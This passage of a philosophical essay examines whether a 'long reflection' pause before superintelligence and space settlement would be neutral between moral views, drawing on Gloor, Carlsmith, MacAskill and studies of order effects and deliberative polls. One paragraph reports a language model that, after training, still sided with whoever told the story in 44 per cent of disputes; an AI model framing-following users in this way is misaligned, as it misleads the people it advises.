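In a July 2026 comment on Dai's essay, Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a "straw man", because neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until people were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. In the meantime, people could develop narrower tools, such as programs that prove theorems. Ord is also wary of giving the reflection a formal structure, because philosophy has progressed over the past three thousand years without one and a formal process might get stuck.

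Hanson's broader reading had some basis. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill said he wanted "as little locked in as possible", and many small changes can lock things in as firmly as a single large change. Ord's narrow ban would not save the island's language. The best reason for stopping only the large steps is that few groups can take them, so an authority can prevent them without supervising everybody else. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time before especially important choices, which is close to what Ord now describes.

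Forethought suggests modest first steps. New space laws could include a clause forbidding travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. Some restrictions could take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. Major new laws could also expire unless people renewed them, as Thomas Jefferson wanted when he argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Forethought cites Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, as a successful temporary commitment. Its members began with interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones nine years later. Countries outside the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

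Regular renewal would reverse Hanson's veto, since supporters of the pause would have to win each vote. This would guard against a permanent pause, but it would also make a very long one unlikely. If each renewal had a 99 per cent chance of passing, a pause with a vote every 19 years would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting a century. A pause of 10,000 years would need 526 renewals, and the chance of winning them all is about 0.5 per cent.

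Growth creates another difficulty for a narrow ban. Suppose a forbidden AI system costs $100 billion to build today, and the cost halves every ten years. After a century it costs about $100 million, and after two centuries less than $100,000. Inspectors who once watched a handful of companies would then have to watch millions of people. The ban would eventually require the intrusive control that Hanson fears, unless people also stopped progress in computing. A reflection of only a few years would largely avoid this problem. *For A Deep Reflection* expresses hope for one that short, and agrees that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years.

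### Who gains when things stay as they are

A general freeze would favour people who are content with existing arrangements or value stability for its own sake. In the inequality used earlier, their yearly delay loss is zero or negative, and their chance of prevailing rises as everyone else gets used to a static world. The deliberators might also be biased towards existing arrangements. Stocker suggests that Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, and wonders whether philosophers living during the pause would defend their own society as blindly.

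People in power would gain as well. Forethought expects American and Chinese leaders to want to slow a very rapid advance in AI, partly because people who already hold power have little reason to risk a new world order. This makes an agreement more likely, but it is also a reason to doubt that its effects would be neutral.

Reformers would lose most from a general freeze. *For A Deep Reflection* warns that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. But if they had prevented all irreversible social change then, they might have kept slavery on Earth. A strict freeze could even forbid closing factory farms. Each closure is easy to reverse, but after fifty years without factory farms, people might have lost their taste for meat, and restoring the industry might cost more than anyone would pay.

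A rule that allows only uncontroversial changes would have a similar bias. One commenter on Dai's essay proposes starting with changes that almost everyone agrees are not unethical, such as ending poverty, reversing climate change and replacing factory-farmed meat with plants that taste just as good. The commenter isn't sure that replacing meat would qualify. If it doesn't, factory farming continues until enough objectors change their minds.

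A narrow ban removes much of this bias, but not all of it.

| What a person wants | General freeze | Ban on superintelligence and settling other stars |
|---|---|---|
| To preserve the present way of life | Protected from nearly all change | Protected from two large changes |
| Economic growth | Slowed or stopped | Mostly allowed for centuries |
| Radical social reform | Often forbidden | Allowed |
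| To settle other stars | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Medicine that only superintelligence could invent | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the narrow ban, the last two groups bear nearly all of the burden. Explorers who care about the total future lose little by waiting, because distant galaxies become unreachable so slowly. But explorers who want to make the journey themselves can't wait, and neither can people who will die without the medicine. Both groups could be small enough for everyone else to outvote them at each renewal.

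## One person reflecting under ideal conditions

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor describes a case in which one person reflects while the rest of the world stands still. This avoids two problems with a worldwide pause, which needs an authority to enforce it and lets a majority outvote explorers and the dying. If reflection still favours some moral views in Gloor's case, the reason can't be politics or the harm caused by delay.

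### A retreat with an ideal adviser

Gloor imagines a person reflecting in a comfortable place, such as a mansion on a lake in the forest. She has a superintelligent AI adviser that knows the various schools of philosophy, means well, and is as neutral between values as its designers could make it. She can talk to simulated historical figures, or live for a while in virtual reality as someone of another sex or from a poorer family. She can run copies of her younger self to find out what she would believe if she had read the same books in a different order. She stays as long as she likes, then gives the adviser a precise statement of what she values.

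That statement describes her idealised values. Nobody can build such a retreat today, but Gloor uses the idea to ask how far people should trust their current moral convictions and how far they should defer to whatever they would conclude there.

Because everything outside is on hold, the yearly loss from delay, L, is zero, and so is the right side of the earlier inequality, (p − q) × V > L × T. The retreat then helps a moral view whenever p, its chance of guiding the choice afterwards, is higher than q, its chance of guiding the choice now. For a guest who arrives convinced and would act on her view at once, q is already close to 1, so by this measure she has almost nothing to gain. She has a reason to go only if she thinks she might be wrong, and whether she could be wrong depends on what would make a moral view wrong.

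### Whether there is anything to find

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, if it is wrong to create one miserable life for the sake of ninety-nine happy ones, it would still be wrong if every living person approved, just as the Earth went round the Sun even when people believed the opposite. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Gloor, an anti-realist, thinks that any moral realism with practical importance implies that well-informed and philosophically sophisticated people would agree after ideal reflection. He expects that some of them would still disagree.

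He compares morality with athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter train for different bodies, and no amount of research will show which of them is really fit. But a runner who has chosen marathons can still train badly. In the same way, an anti-realist can be wrong about her own idealised values, even if there are no moral truths. Carlsmith (2021) gives two examples of such mistakes in *On the limits of idealized values*. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot that feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised that she was trying to impress a friend.

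There are four possibilities. In the first, moral truths exist and reflection finds them, so people who were wrong discover their mistake during a pause, as MacAskill hopes.

In the second, moral truths exist but reflection does not track them, so a guest could arrive with a true belief and leave with a false one. Gloor lists several ways this could happen. Some arguments might persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. A guest who wanted to study pleasure could spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget her ideals. She might taste a sweet so delicious that she gave up all her other values for it, and feel as if she had been convinced.

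In the third case, there are no moral truths, but each person's idealised values are stable, so a person would reach the same conclusion however she went about reflecting. She would learn what her own idealised values are, but another person may learn that his are different, in which case the pause wouldn't settle which of them should decide what happens to the galaxies.

In the fourth case, her idealised values depend on how she runs the reflection. Gloor calls such values under-defined. Her reflection could then lead to any of several outcomes, and whoever designs the retreat influences which one.

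The table compares two guests, using invented numbers. The first gives 95 per cent credence to a suffering-focused view and 5 per cent to the total view. The second gives each view 50 per cent. Where reflection misses the truth or its result depends on how it is run, it is equally likely to lead to either view.

| Possibility | What counts as success | Convinced guest, before and after | Undecided guest, before and after |
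|---|---|---|---|
| Truths exist and reflection finds them | Acting on the true view | 95% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Truths exist but reflection misses them | Acting on the true view | 95% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| No truths, but stable idealised values | Acting on her idealised values | 95% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Idealised values depend on the run | Acting on the view she arrived with | 100% → 50% | No view to lose |

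The undecided guest never loses. The convinced guest gains five points in two rows and loses 45 or 50 in the other two. If she thinks the two possibilities in which she loses are equally likely, she should go only if she is more than about 90 per cent sure that one of the other two is true. Even the gain in the third row is a gain only if she wants to follow her idealised values. If she prefers her present ones, the 5 per cent chance of changing her mind is a loss.

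Gloor thinks the last row should count even if no moral view is true, though a realist might object that nobody would then lose anything by switching. He argues that a person who dedicates her life to relieving suffering does so because of what suffering is like, and would have the same reason whether or not every other thinker ended up agreeing with her. If she gives up that commitment for an arbitrary result, he thinks her loss is as bad as missing the truth would be.

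The convinced guest's reluctance depends heavily on how sure she is. If she were 70 per cent sure of her view, she should go as long as the good possibilities had a combined chance above about 54 per cent. The numbers would be the same for a guest equally convinced of the total view, so the retreat as described so far disadvantages firmly held views regardless of their content.

### Whether reflection steadies moral judgement

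Experiments can give some idea of how likely the bad possibilities are. If the order in which people hear about cases changes their moral judgements, two guests who receive the same information in different orders could leave with different values.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of dilemmas such as the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone pushes a person into its path to stop it. People usually think pushing is worse, but those who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly than those who read Switch first.

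The order in which philosophers read the two cases, Switch and Push, affected their judgments about as much as it affected everyone else's. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel 2011) reports that 54 per cent of philosophers rated the cases as morally equal when Switch came first, and 73 per cent when Push came first. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 per cent. The order also seemed to affect their principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. It was endorsed by 62 per cent of the philosophers who read Switch first and 46 per cent of those who read Push first.

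Their second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether reflection helps. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the other half. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop, a case in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

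| Who judged, and what they judged | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All participants: Push and Switch equally bad or good | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| All participants: Drop and Switch equally bad or good | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Philosophers: would gamble with lives in a disaster | 32% (outcomes as people "saved") | 79% (outcomes as people who "die") |
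| Others: would gamble with lives in a disaster | 43% (outcomes as people "saved") | 83% (outcomes as people who "die") |

Reflection changed people's answers. Among those who had to reflect, 39 per cent rated their two trolley cases as equal, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that reflection, expertise on these very problems or a previously stable opinion reduced the influence of order or wording. The earlier effect of order on principles did not recur, however. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second.

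Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five effects, including the "saved" and "die" wording again, and found that philosophers did slightly better. In one case, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve when the question mentioned the five he would save instead of the one he would kill, while philosophers showed no significant difference. But the wording of the scenarios still influenced philosophers overall, and the gap between the two groups was too small to rule out chance.

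These experiments show that years of training and a short pause are not enough to remove the effect of order, but they can't show that the retreat would fail, because a minute's thought is very different from a thousand years. The guest could have her copies read the cases in every possible order and see whether they agreed. If half of them accepted pushing and half didn't, she would know that her judgement was unstable, but not which half to believe. Order could also matter more over a long stay. Gloor suggests that a person may grow more attached to her principles each time she makes all her beliefs fit together, so an argument she hears in the first year could affect how she responds to thousands of later ones.

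Someone has to choose which argument comes first, and in the retreat that may be the adviser. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that argued for stricter or more lenient moral standards. Some effects lasted, but a modest change in how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers had mostly faded two weeks later. The chatbot was trying to persuade people, so the study doesn't show what effect a neutral adviser would have.

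But neutrality is hard to verify, because an adviser can be consistent in one way and easily swayed in another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained on moral argument. In difficult dilemmas, the trained model reversed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of pairs when the order of the options was switched, down from 14.3 per cent before training. But it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often than before, and in 44 per cent of disputes it still sided with whoever was telling the story.

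### Which reflection counts

Even if the order of arguments made no difference, someone would have to decide which kind of reflection has authority. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, who would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirrored machines for a purpose no human could understand. It tells him creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or has become an alien.

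Books raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a novel with no factual errors turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it would call it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would say it had opened her eyes. It is unclear whether her ideal reflection should include reading the novel.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure and finds problems with each. One is to prescribe the same procedure for everyone, such as giving them full information. But people could have all the facts and still not know how to weigh a simple theory against a strong intuition. Another is to use the procedure each person now prefers, but a person's preferences may conflict, and some people would choose a procedure that made their false beliefs permanent. The third is to use the procedure each person would choose if they were already idealised. This is circular,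 like asking a group that can't agree on a voting method to settle the matter with the best voting method. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the procedure doesn't help either, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

He thinks hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to torture cats, so he doesn't conclude that anything goes. He may also be wise to trust those versions over his present self on many questions. But he treats them as advisers and still has to decide which of them to follow. In his view, people can't wait for ideal conditions to find out who they are, and must often "actively create" themselves now.

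People with today's values have to choose the setting, the company, the adviser and the time to stop before anyone can reflect, which matters for the claim that reflecting first commits nobody to an answer. Gloor asks why people qualified to make these choices in advance are not also qualified to form moral convictions in advance. A person who defers to the outcome of this reflection has already decided to trust the procedure more than her own sense that, say, agony is worse than anything else. That is a disputed position about moral knowledge. Someone with any of the three families of view could hold it, but someone certain of her view has little reason to.

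### Whether different people would agree

MacAskill once hoped that people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, but he is now much more doubtful. He and the researcher Fin Moorhouse explain why in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

People with different moral views agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may end once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible might create minds in a constant, featureless bliss, but someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied preferences would see little value in those minds, because they would want hardly anything.

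No one has reflected for very long yet, so people who agree now might still disagree after much more reflection. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are at most twenty metres apart, but after a hundred miles they could be two hundred miles apart. However, this comparison assumes that the walkers have no common destination. If both were heading for the same mountain, a longer walk would bring them together.

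Forethought therefore argues separately that people are unlikely to reach the same moral views through reflection. If moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange. They might learn it and not care or, if believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, avoid learning it so they don't have to act on it. If anti-realism is true, only similar starting points would lead people to similar views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would need to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best and what kind of brain produced it most efficiently.

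Superintelligent advisers would help with disagreements that rest on factual mistakes or bad logic. They could also run billions of simulated reflections for each person. But people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore conclusions they find alien. People who alter their own minds could drift further apart. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, explains that each alteration can make further alterations more or less likely, so people's final views may depend on their starting views.

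The realist half of this argument is less convincing than the other. People have come to accept many strange conclusions in physics, and a guest who has centuries to get used to a moral truth might come to care about it. But the series is right that agreement would need an explanation, and more thinking time doesn't provide one. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargains between people who still disagree.

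If people don't converge, a view's chance of prevailing depends partly on how many people start close to it. People with a strict suffering-focused view are a small minority, so they can't count on reflection to win over everyone else. They also have less reason to fear that all careful thinkers will eventually agree that they are wrong.

### Conservative and open-minded guests

A person reflecting can protect herself by deciding in advance what she will reconsider. Gloor distinguishes conservative reflection, in which a person guards some of her convictions, from open-minded reflection, in which she tries to learn as much as possible before forming any. Most people would fall somewhere between the two, and he thinks no single balance is best for everyone. Even an open-minded person has to become more conservative eventually, or she would never finish reflecting.

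He gives two good reasons for forming some convictions early. A person may understand the alternatives well enough to state them as their supporters would, and still be unable to help being convinced of her own view. Or she may doubt that she could resist unwanted changes in the retreat, and care too much about her view to risk it. Believing that anti-realism makes it impossible to be wrong about one's values would be a bad reason. But someone should defer to reflection if she suspects that new science or philosophy would change how she sees the whole range of options.

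One commenter thinks the case for deferring is overwhelming. He says he is so confused about questions such as the nature of consciousness that he can't see how forming moral convictions could be safe, and he expects better arguments to come along. Gloor replies that a conviction is only high confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people will occasionally be wrong about this. On this account, convictions are less dangerous than the commenter fears, but that doesn't show that anyone's confidence is justified.

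A conservative guest could treat the priority of suffering as settled and spend her time on whether insects feel pain. She would avoid most of the losses in the table and still learn a great deal. But if a believer in the total view also treated his starting point as settled, the two would leave disagreeing as much as before about whether suffering takes priority. A reflection-first plan meant to resolve such disputes requires people to be open-minded, which is most demanding for those who are already convinced.

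### A place with no emergencies

The retreat could weaken the guest's desperation to help as well as her conviction. Gloor traces the desperation behind many people's causes to a thought described by Nate Soares, that they would give their whole lives to the world's hundredth biggest problem but can't because there are 99 bigger ones. This feeling would be out of place in the retreat, where there are no factory farms to close and nobody to lift out of poverty, and where the guest's own illnesses and hardships are gone. Her reflection may feel less like a mission than like writing the novel she has always dreamed of.

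Gloor expects this to change what kind of person she becomes, making her more likely to end up as "someone who prevents plans for future utopia from going poorly" than as someone who deals with harm happening now. This is the most direct reason to think that reflection weakens urgent views, because it doesn't require her to hear any argument against them. Among people with suffering-focused views, this threatens the motivation of those who care most about animals alive today. Those who worry about s-risks may keep more of theirs, because they already think about how plans for the future could go wrong.

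She could also keep her opinion and lose her commitment. Suppose that 30 of every 100 guests arrive with a suffering-focused view, and 20 of those 30 are ready to devote their lives to it. When the guests leave, 35 hold the view but only five would devote their lives to it. The view then does slightly better if everyone votes on what to do with the galaxies, but much worse if the outcome depends on who organises and campaigns.

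Defenders of reflection can argue that this is an improvement. Hospitals discourage surgeons from operating on their own children, because fear and love can spoil their judgement. Someone who has just watched a film about a slaughterhouse may likewise be unable to think about anything else, even larger harms that nobody has filmed. If her commitment to a cause disappears after a few calm years, perhaps the commitment came from panic and the cause never deserved it.

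Calm does not remove every bias, though. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025) reports that the order of dilemmas affects people's judgements even when the dilemmas arouse little emotion. Emotion can also inform judgement as well as distort it. Carlsmith describes Ernesto, who is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. If he could consider the matter coolly, he would want himself to do it. By contrast, Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, would give the money to charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Carlsmith asks why people should trust their calm judgements over their emotional ones, and he doubts that the facts can answer this.

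The same doubt applies to pain. A person in agony is sure that nothing matters more than making it stop. A year later, rested and comfortable, she may think that a good life was worth the pain. She can reason better now, but she remembers the pain only dimly, so it is hard to say whether she was better informed then or now.

Gloor notes that guests could guard against losing their sense of urgency. The adviser could let them feel what a caged hen feels, or show them the farms that will start up again when the pause ends. Somebody would have to decide how often to do this, because a guest who never sees the hens may forget why they mattered, and one who feels what they feel every morning may be unable to consider anything else.

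## A worldwide deliberation and who takes part in it

Gloor's guest reflects alone, so nobody can outvote her, flatter her or talk over her. MacAskill's long reflection is a 10,000-year debate among perhaps ten billion people, and it could favour some moral views because of who speaks, who listens and who is missing.

In an interview that MichaelA quotes, Wiblin joked about turning whole planets over to academic philosophy. MacAskill admitted that a moral philosopher who calls moral philosophy incredibly important "might seem very self-serving", but he thought the conclusion followed anyway if people take moral uncertainty seriously and can make some progress. That is a fair answer, since people can be right about things that benefit them. But it would still help to know how well deliberation has worked in practice, and political scientists have some results.

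### What two days of deliberation do to opinion

The Deliberative Poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, is the closest thing to a small trial of the long reflection. Organisers invite a representative sample of the public and send them briefing material. Participants then spend a day or two discussing an issue in small moderated groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another. They answer the same survey before and after.

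Opinions often change during deliberation. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* cites Fishkin's finding that opinion shifted significantly on 72 per cent of 58 measures of policy attitudes in nine national polls. But Han, Fishkin and Luskin point out in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* that if about as many people move in each direction, the overall result may not change. A moral view therefore gains from deliberation only if more people move towards it than away from it.

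Critics suspect that deliberation pushes people in one direction. In 2004, the American judge Richard Posner wrote that he sensed "a power grab by the articulate class" in a plan for a national day of political discussion. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger tested this suspicion in *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (2010), using 65 survey statements on which opinion had shifted significantly in Deliberative Polls, mostly in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Trained coders who did not know what the study was testing rated how strongly each statement expressed each of five values. The researchers then checked whether support had risen more for statements that expressed a given value.

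| Value | Meaning | Correlation with the change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitanism | Seeing issues across national borders | 0.21 |
| Egalitarianism | Preferring equality to hierarchy | 0.17 |
| Collectivism | Preferring shared aims to individualism | 0.11 |
| Liberalism | The American left as opposed to the right | 0.02 |
| Sustainability | Protecting the welfare of future generations | −0.13 |

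Participants moved towards cosmopolitan statements and, less clearly, towards egalitarian ones, but neither left nor right gained overall. One possible reason is that people who spend two days listening to strangers begin to see more from the strangers' point of view. Another is that rules treating everyone as equals make equality seem the natural standard for policy. A third is that some conservative ideas, such as holding people responsible for their own misfortune, are awkward to voice in mixed company.

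But the evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how opinion changed. The p-value for cosmopolitanism was 0.04, in a test for a shift in one direction only. Five independent tests of that kind have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one result that reaches the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. The paper also gives collectivism a p-value of 0.09, which looks like a mistake, because a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements should give about 0.19. The sample included only statements on which opinion had changed significantly, because Fishkin's centre had published no others. Gastil and colleagues present the study mainly as a demonstration of a method.

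None of the five scales measured whether people put suffering first. Sustainability, which is about people who will live later, comes closest to a concern of the total view. It showed no gain, but the study could have missed a change in concern for future people, because a sample of 65 could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more.

The largest correlations came from the 25 statements about facts, such as whether free trade creates jobs, at 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. Participants may therefore have changed their factual beliefs more than their values. They could have learned something true or absorbed a slant in the briefing material.

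### When a shift is a bias

Suppose most jurors in a trial start out undecided and vote to convict after discussing the fingerprints. The discussion favoured the prosecution, but that alone doesn't make it biased. It would be biased if juries also tended to convict innocent people. Researchers can sometimes check this, for example when DNA evidence later clears a prisoner. They have no such check for moral conclusions, so they have to look at how people came to change their minds.

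| Possible cause of a shift | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People learned something | Those who gain most knowledge shift most, and people who study balanced material alone shift the same way |
| The material was slanted | The shift shrinks or reverses when people with opposing views write the material |
| Participants felt social pressure | The shift is smaller in secret answers, fades after people go home, or depends on who sat at the same table |
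| Unusual people took part | The shift is smaller when organisers also persuade reluctant people to come |

*Deliberative Distortions?* provides some evidence about social pressure from 21 Deliberative Polls, covering 2,601 combinations of a discussion group and an issue. It examines whether group members became more alike, became more extreme or moved towards the views of the socially advantaged. None of these happened routinely or strongly. If anything, groups became slightly more moderate and moved slightly away from the views of the advantaged. This counts against Posner's suspicion, at least where a trained moderator keeps order. But comparing groups can't reveal a pressure that affects every group equally, such as a shared sense of what decent people say in public.

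Organisers can test whether participants influence one another by assigning them to tables at random. If people seated with more vegetarians later eat less meat, their tablemates must have influenced them. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, applied a new method of measuring persuasion in small groups to a large randomised experiment. Random assignment can show that people influenced one another, but not whether they did so through good arguments or social pressure.

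Another clue is whether participants all shift their views together. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) proposes measuring this with Kendall's tau in two large online Deliberative Polls covering 32 countries, the first with 6,342 participants. Kendall's tau compares every pair of participants before and after deliberation. It is 1 if the person in each pair who agreed more with a statement still does afterwards, and −1 if every pair has swapped places.

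Suppose four people rate their support for settling space at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and after a debate they rate it at 3, 5, 7 and 9, in the same order. The average has risen by one and tau is 1. If their new ratings were instead 9, 3, 7 and 5, the average and spread would be the same as in the first case, but four of the six pairs of people would have swapped order, so tau would be −0.33. In the first case everybody moved by the same amount, which one might expect from slanted material or a general pressure to conform. In the second, people seem to have responded to the debate in very different ways. Neither result is conclusive, because one good argument could also move everybody equally, and careless answers would also shuffle the order.

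Even a shift in moral views that comes entirely from learning is not neutral in its effects. If many people ignore fish because they believe fish feel no pain, and the deliberators learn that fish do feel pain, views that give weight to fish suffering will gain followers. Supporters of other views would have little reason to call this unfair. They would have a stronger complaint if the deliberation favoured a view for reasons unrelated to whether it was right, such as how comfortable it is to defend in front of strangers.

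### Philosophers and everyone else

How much philosophers led the debate would also matter, because their starting points differ from other people's. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans recruited online to judge imaginary populations, in nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants.

In the first, some participants imagined a world in which everyone was either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. On average, they thought about 75 per cent of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, which is three happy people for each unhappy one. They may have thought that torture is more intense than love. A later experiment therefore used mild feelings and told participants that the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense. The average fell to about 62 per cent,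 or roughly three happy people for every two unhappy ones. The most common answer was 51 per cent, which gives happiness and unhappiness equal weight.

So the average participant gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, but far less than a strict suffering-focused view does. But answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites another result, in which people were asked when they would push a button to create a new world. On average they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The empty planet described at the start, with ninety-nine good lives for each life of agony, would fall just short of that ratio. The centre promotes suffering-focused ethics and has an interest in this reading, but it is right that settling space is more like creating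 a new world than judging an existing one.

Participants disagreed with philosophers in two ways. Many moral philosophers find it intuitive that creating a happy person is neutral, which is the idea behind person-affecting views. Participants thought adding a happy person to a world was good, and about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. Most philosophers also reject the average view, on which the best population has the highest average welfare, because it can recommend adding miserable people to a world where everyone else is even more miserable. Participants tended to accept adding people in that case. If philosophers set the terms of a worldwide debate, it might therefore start with more sympathy for person-affecting views, and less for the average view, than the public has.

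Caviola and colleagues also tested the effect of reflection by telling some participants to follow their first reaction and others to "think long and hard". The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (favouring the population with the better average) to 7 (favouring the one with the better total), where 4 means no preference.

| Choice | First reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at +100, or 100,000 at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
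| 1,000 people at +100, or 100,000 at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 people at +100, or a billion at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 people at −100, or the same people plus 1,000 at −90 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

Reflection moved people towards the total view and away from the average view, but in the last row they still leaned towards adding a thousand people in terrible suffering. The instructions explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers.

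Learning could explain the shift. People have to multiply to compare totals. In a related experiment, at most about a third of participants calculated a population's total correctly, while more than 85 per cent got the average right. Those who thought for longer may have noticed that the number of people matters. But they were also instructed not to follow their gut reaction "blindly", and some may have taken this as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Repeating the experiment with instructions that praise both first reactions and second thoughts would help to separate the two explanations.

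Nobody in these experiments reflected on how to weigh suffering against happiness, so the results don't show whether reflection would lead people to give suffering more or less weight. Stijn Bruers, a reviewer quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, suspects that people may become more willing to treat creating misery as worse than creating happiness is good when that would avoid a repugnant conclusion, especially after reflection. This is a prediction, and the experiments allowed only brief reflection. We have slightly better reason to expect reflection to help the total view against the average view than to expect it to help or harm suffering-focused views.

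### The dead, the animals and the unborn

The same ten billion people could not debate for 10,000 years, because nearly all of them would die in the first century. If people lived for 73 years on average, about 1.4 trillion would die during the deliberation, and the ten billion who decided its outcome would be fewer than one in a hundred of all participants. Those who died earlier could leave arguments behind, but they would have no vote in the final decision. If their votes were instead recorded and counted at the end, earlier generations would have an enormous majority, even over people who had since learned that their ancestors were mistaken.

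The people who begin a long deliberation will die before it ends, and this matters more for some moral views than for others. Someone who cares about the total future can be content to leave a good argument to her successors. A person-affecting view gives special weight to people already alive, who will be dead when the decision is made. Just as many people could hold that kind of view at the end, but they would give special weight to themselves and would not be speaking for the people it was meant to protect when the pause began.

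Animals can't take part, although farmed animals alone outnumber people. People would have to speak for them, as guardians speak for infants in court. A guardian can say with some confidence that a hen wants to escape pain, but not whether the hen would prefer a short life on a decent farm to no life. Suffering-focused and total views can give opposite answers here, so the choice of guardian might decide the answer before the deliberation begins.

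Giving everyone a share instead of a vote doesn't avoid the problem. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that one could divide the universe among the ten billion people then alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. Ord's later estimate of how many galaxies people can still reach would give them about two each. MacAskill wasn't sure this was the best process, because if there is a correct moral view, many people might miss it. Dividing the universe this way would also leave animals, the dead and the unborn with nothing unless somebody chose to give them something. Aldred asks whether every being whose welfare matters should get a share, perhaps adjusted for how much it matters, and says he found no real discussion of the question. If the 24 billion farmed land animals alive at any time got the same share as each of the ten billion people, humanity would have 29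 per cent of the galaxies. If mites and springtails counted as well, humanity's share would fall to about a billionth. The shares would have to reflect how much each creature's welfare matters, but the deliberation is supposed to work that out.

Beings who do not yet exist raise a harder problem, because whether their interests count is one of the things in dispute. Suppose each person who might live on the empty planet gets a representative, and ninety-nine out of a hundred representatives would vote to send the ships. The ships would leave, even though sending them would be wrong on a strict suffering-focused view. Holders of person-affecting views would object to counting votes on behalf of people who may never exist. But if only the living vote, nearly everyone whose interests are at stake on the total view goes unrepresented. Any rule about representing the unborn therefore favours some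 of these views before the debate starts.

### People who already have the answer

The debate also assumes that participants are still looking for an answer. A devout person may believe that scripture has already revealed what is valuable, though she can still learn from others how to apply it. If the deliberators treat scripture as one opinion among many, she may feel they have rejected her view before discussing it. MacAskill wants to avoid committing to any single method in ethics, which should leave room for hers. But it seems difficult for one process to accept both that every belief is open to revision and that some are not.

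She might still gain from the pause. Religions that seek converts have spread over centuries, and a long, peaceful period in which everyone discussed the purpose of life would give missionaries a large audience. A small tradition that doesn't seek converts would have more to lose, because its young people would grow up in a culture where questioning inherited values was the main activity.

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus, one of Caviola's co-authors, raises the more serious worry that reflection might not change people who would hurt others for pleasure or for their beliefs. Some people with sadistic or psychopathic traits dislike their impulses and would remove them if they could, but others approve of theirs and regard empathy as weakness. Fanatical ideologies forbid doubt and treat doubters as evil, so their followers would resist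 the reflection that is supposed to improve their values. *David Althaus's Shortform* adds that some believers might consider giving up their beliefs the greatest possible evil, and use advanced AI to make reality fit those beliefs instead.

Althaus thinks such people are more dangerous than selfish ones, because a selfish person is usually indifferent to suffering and can be offered something in exchange for avoiding it. A sadist wants suffering, and many fanatics think their enemies deserve it. On a suffering-focused view, such people controlling even part of the future would be far worse than losing some galaxies full of happy lives.

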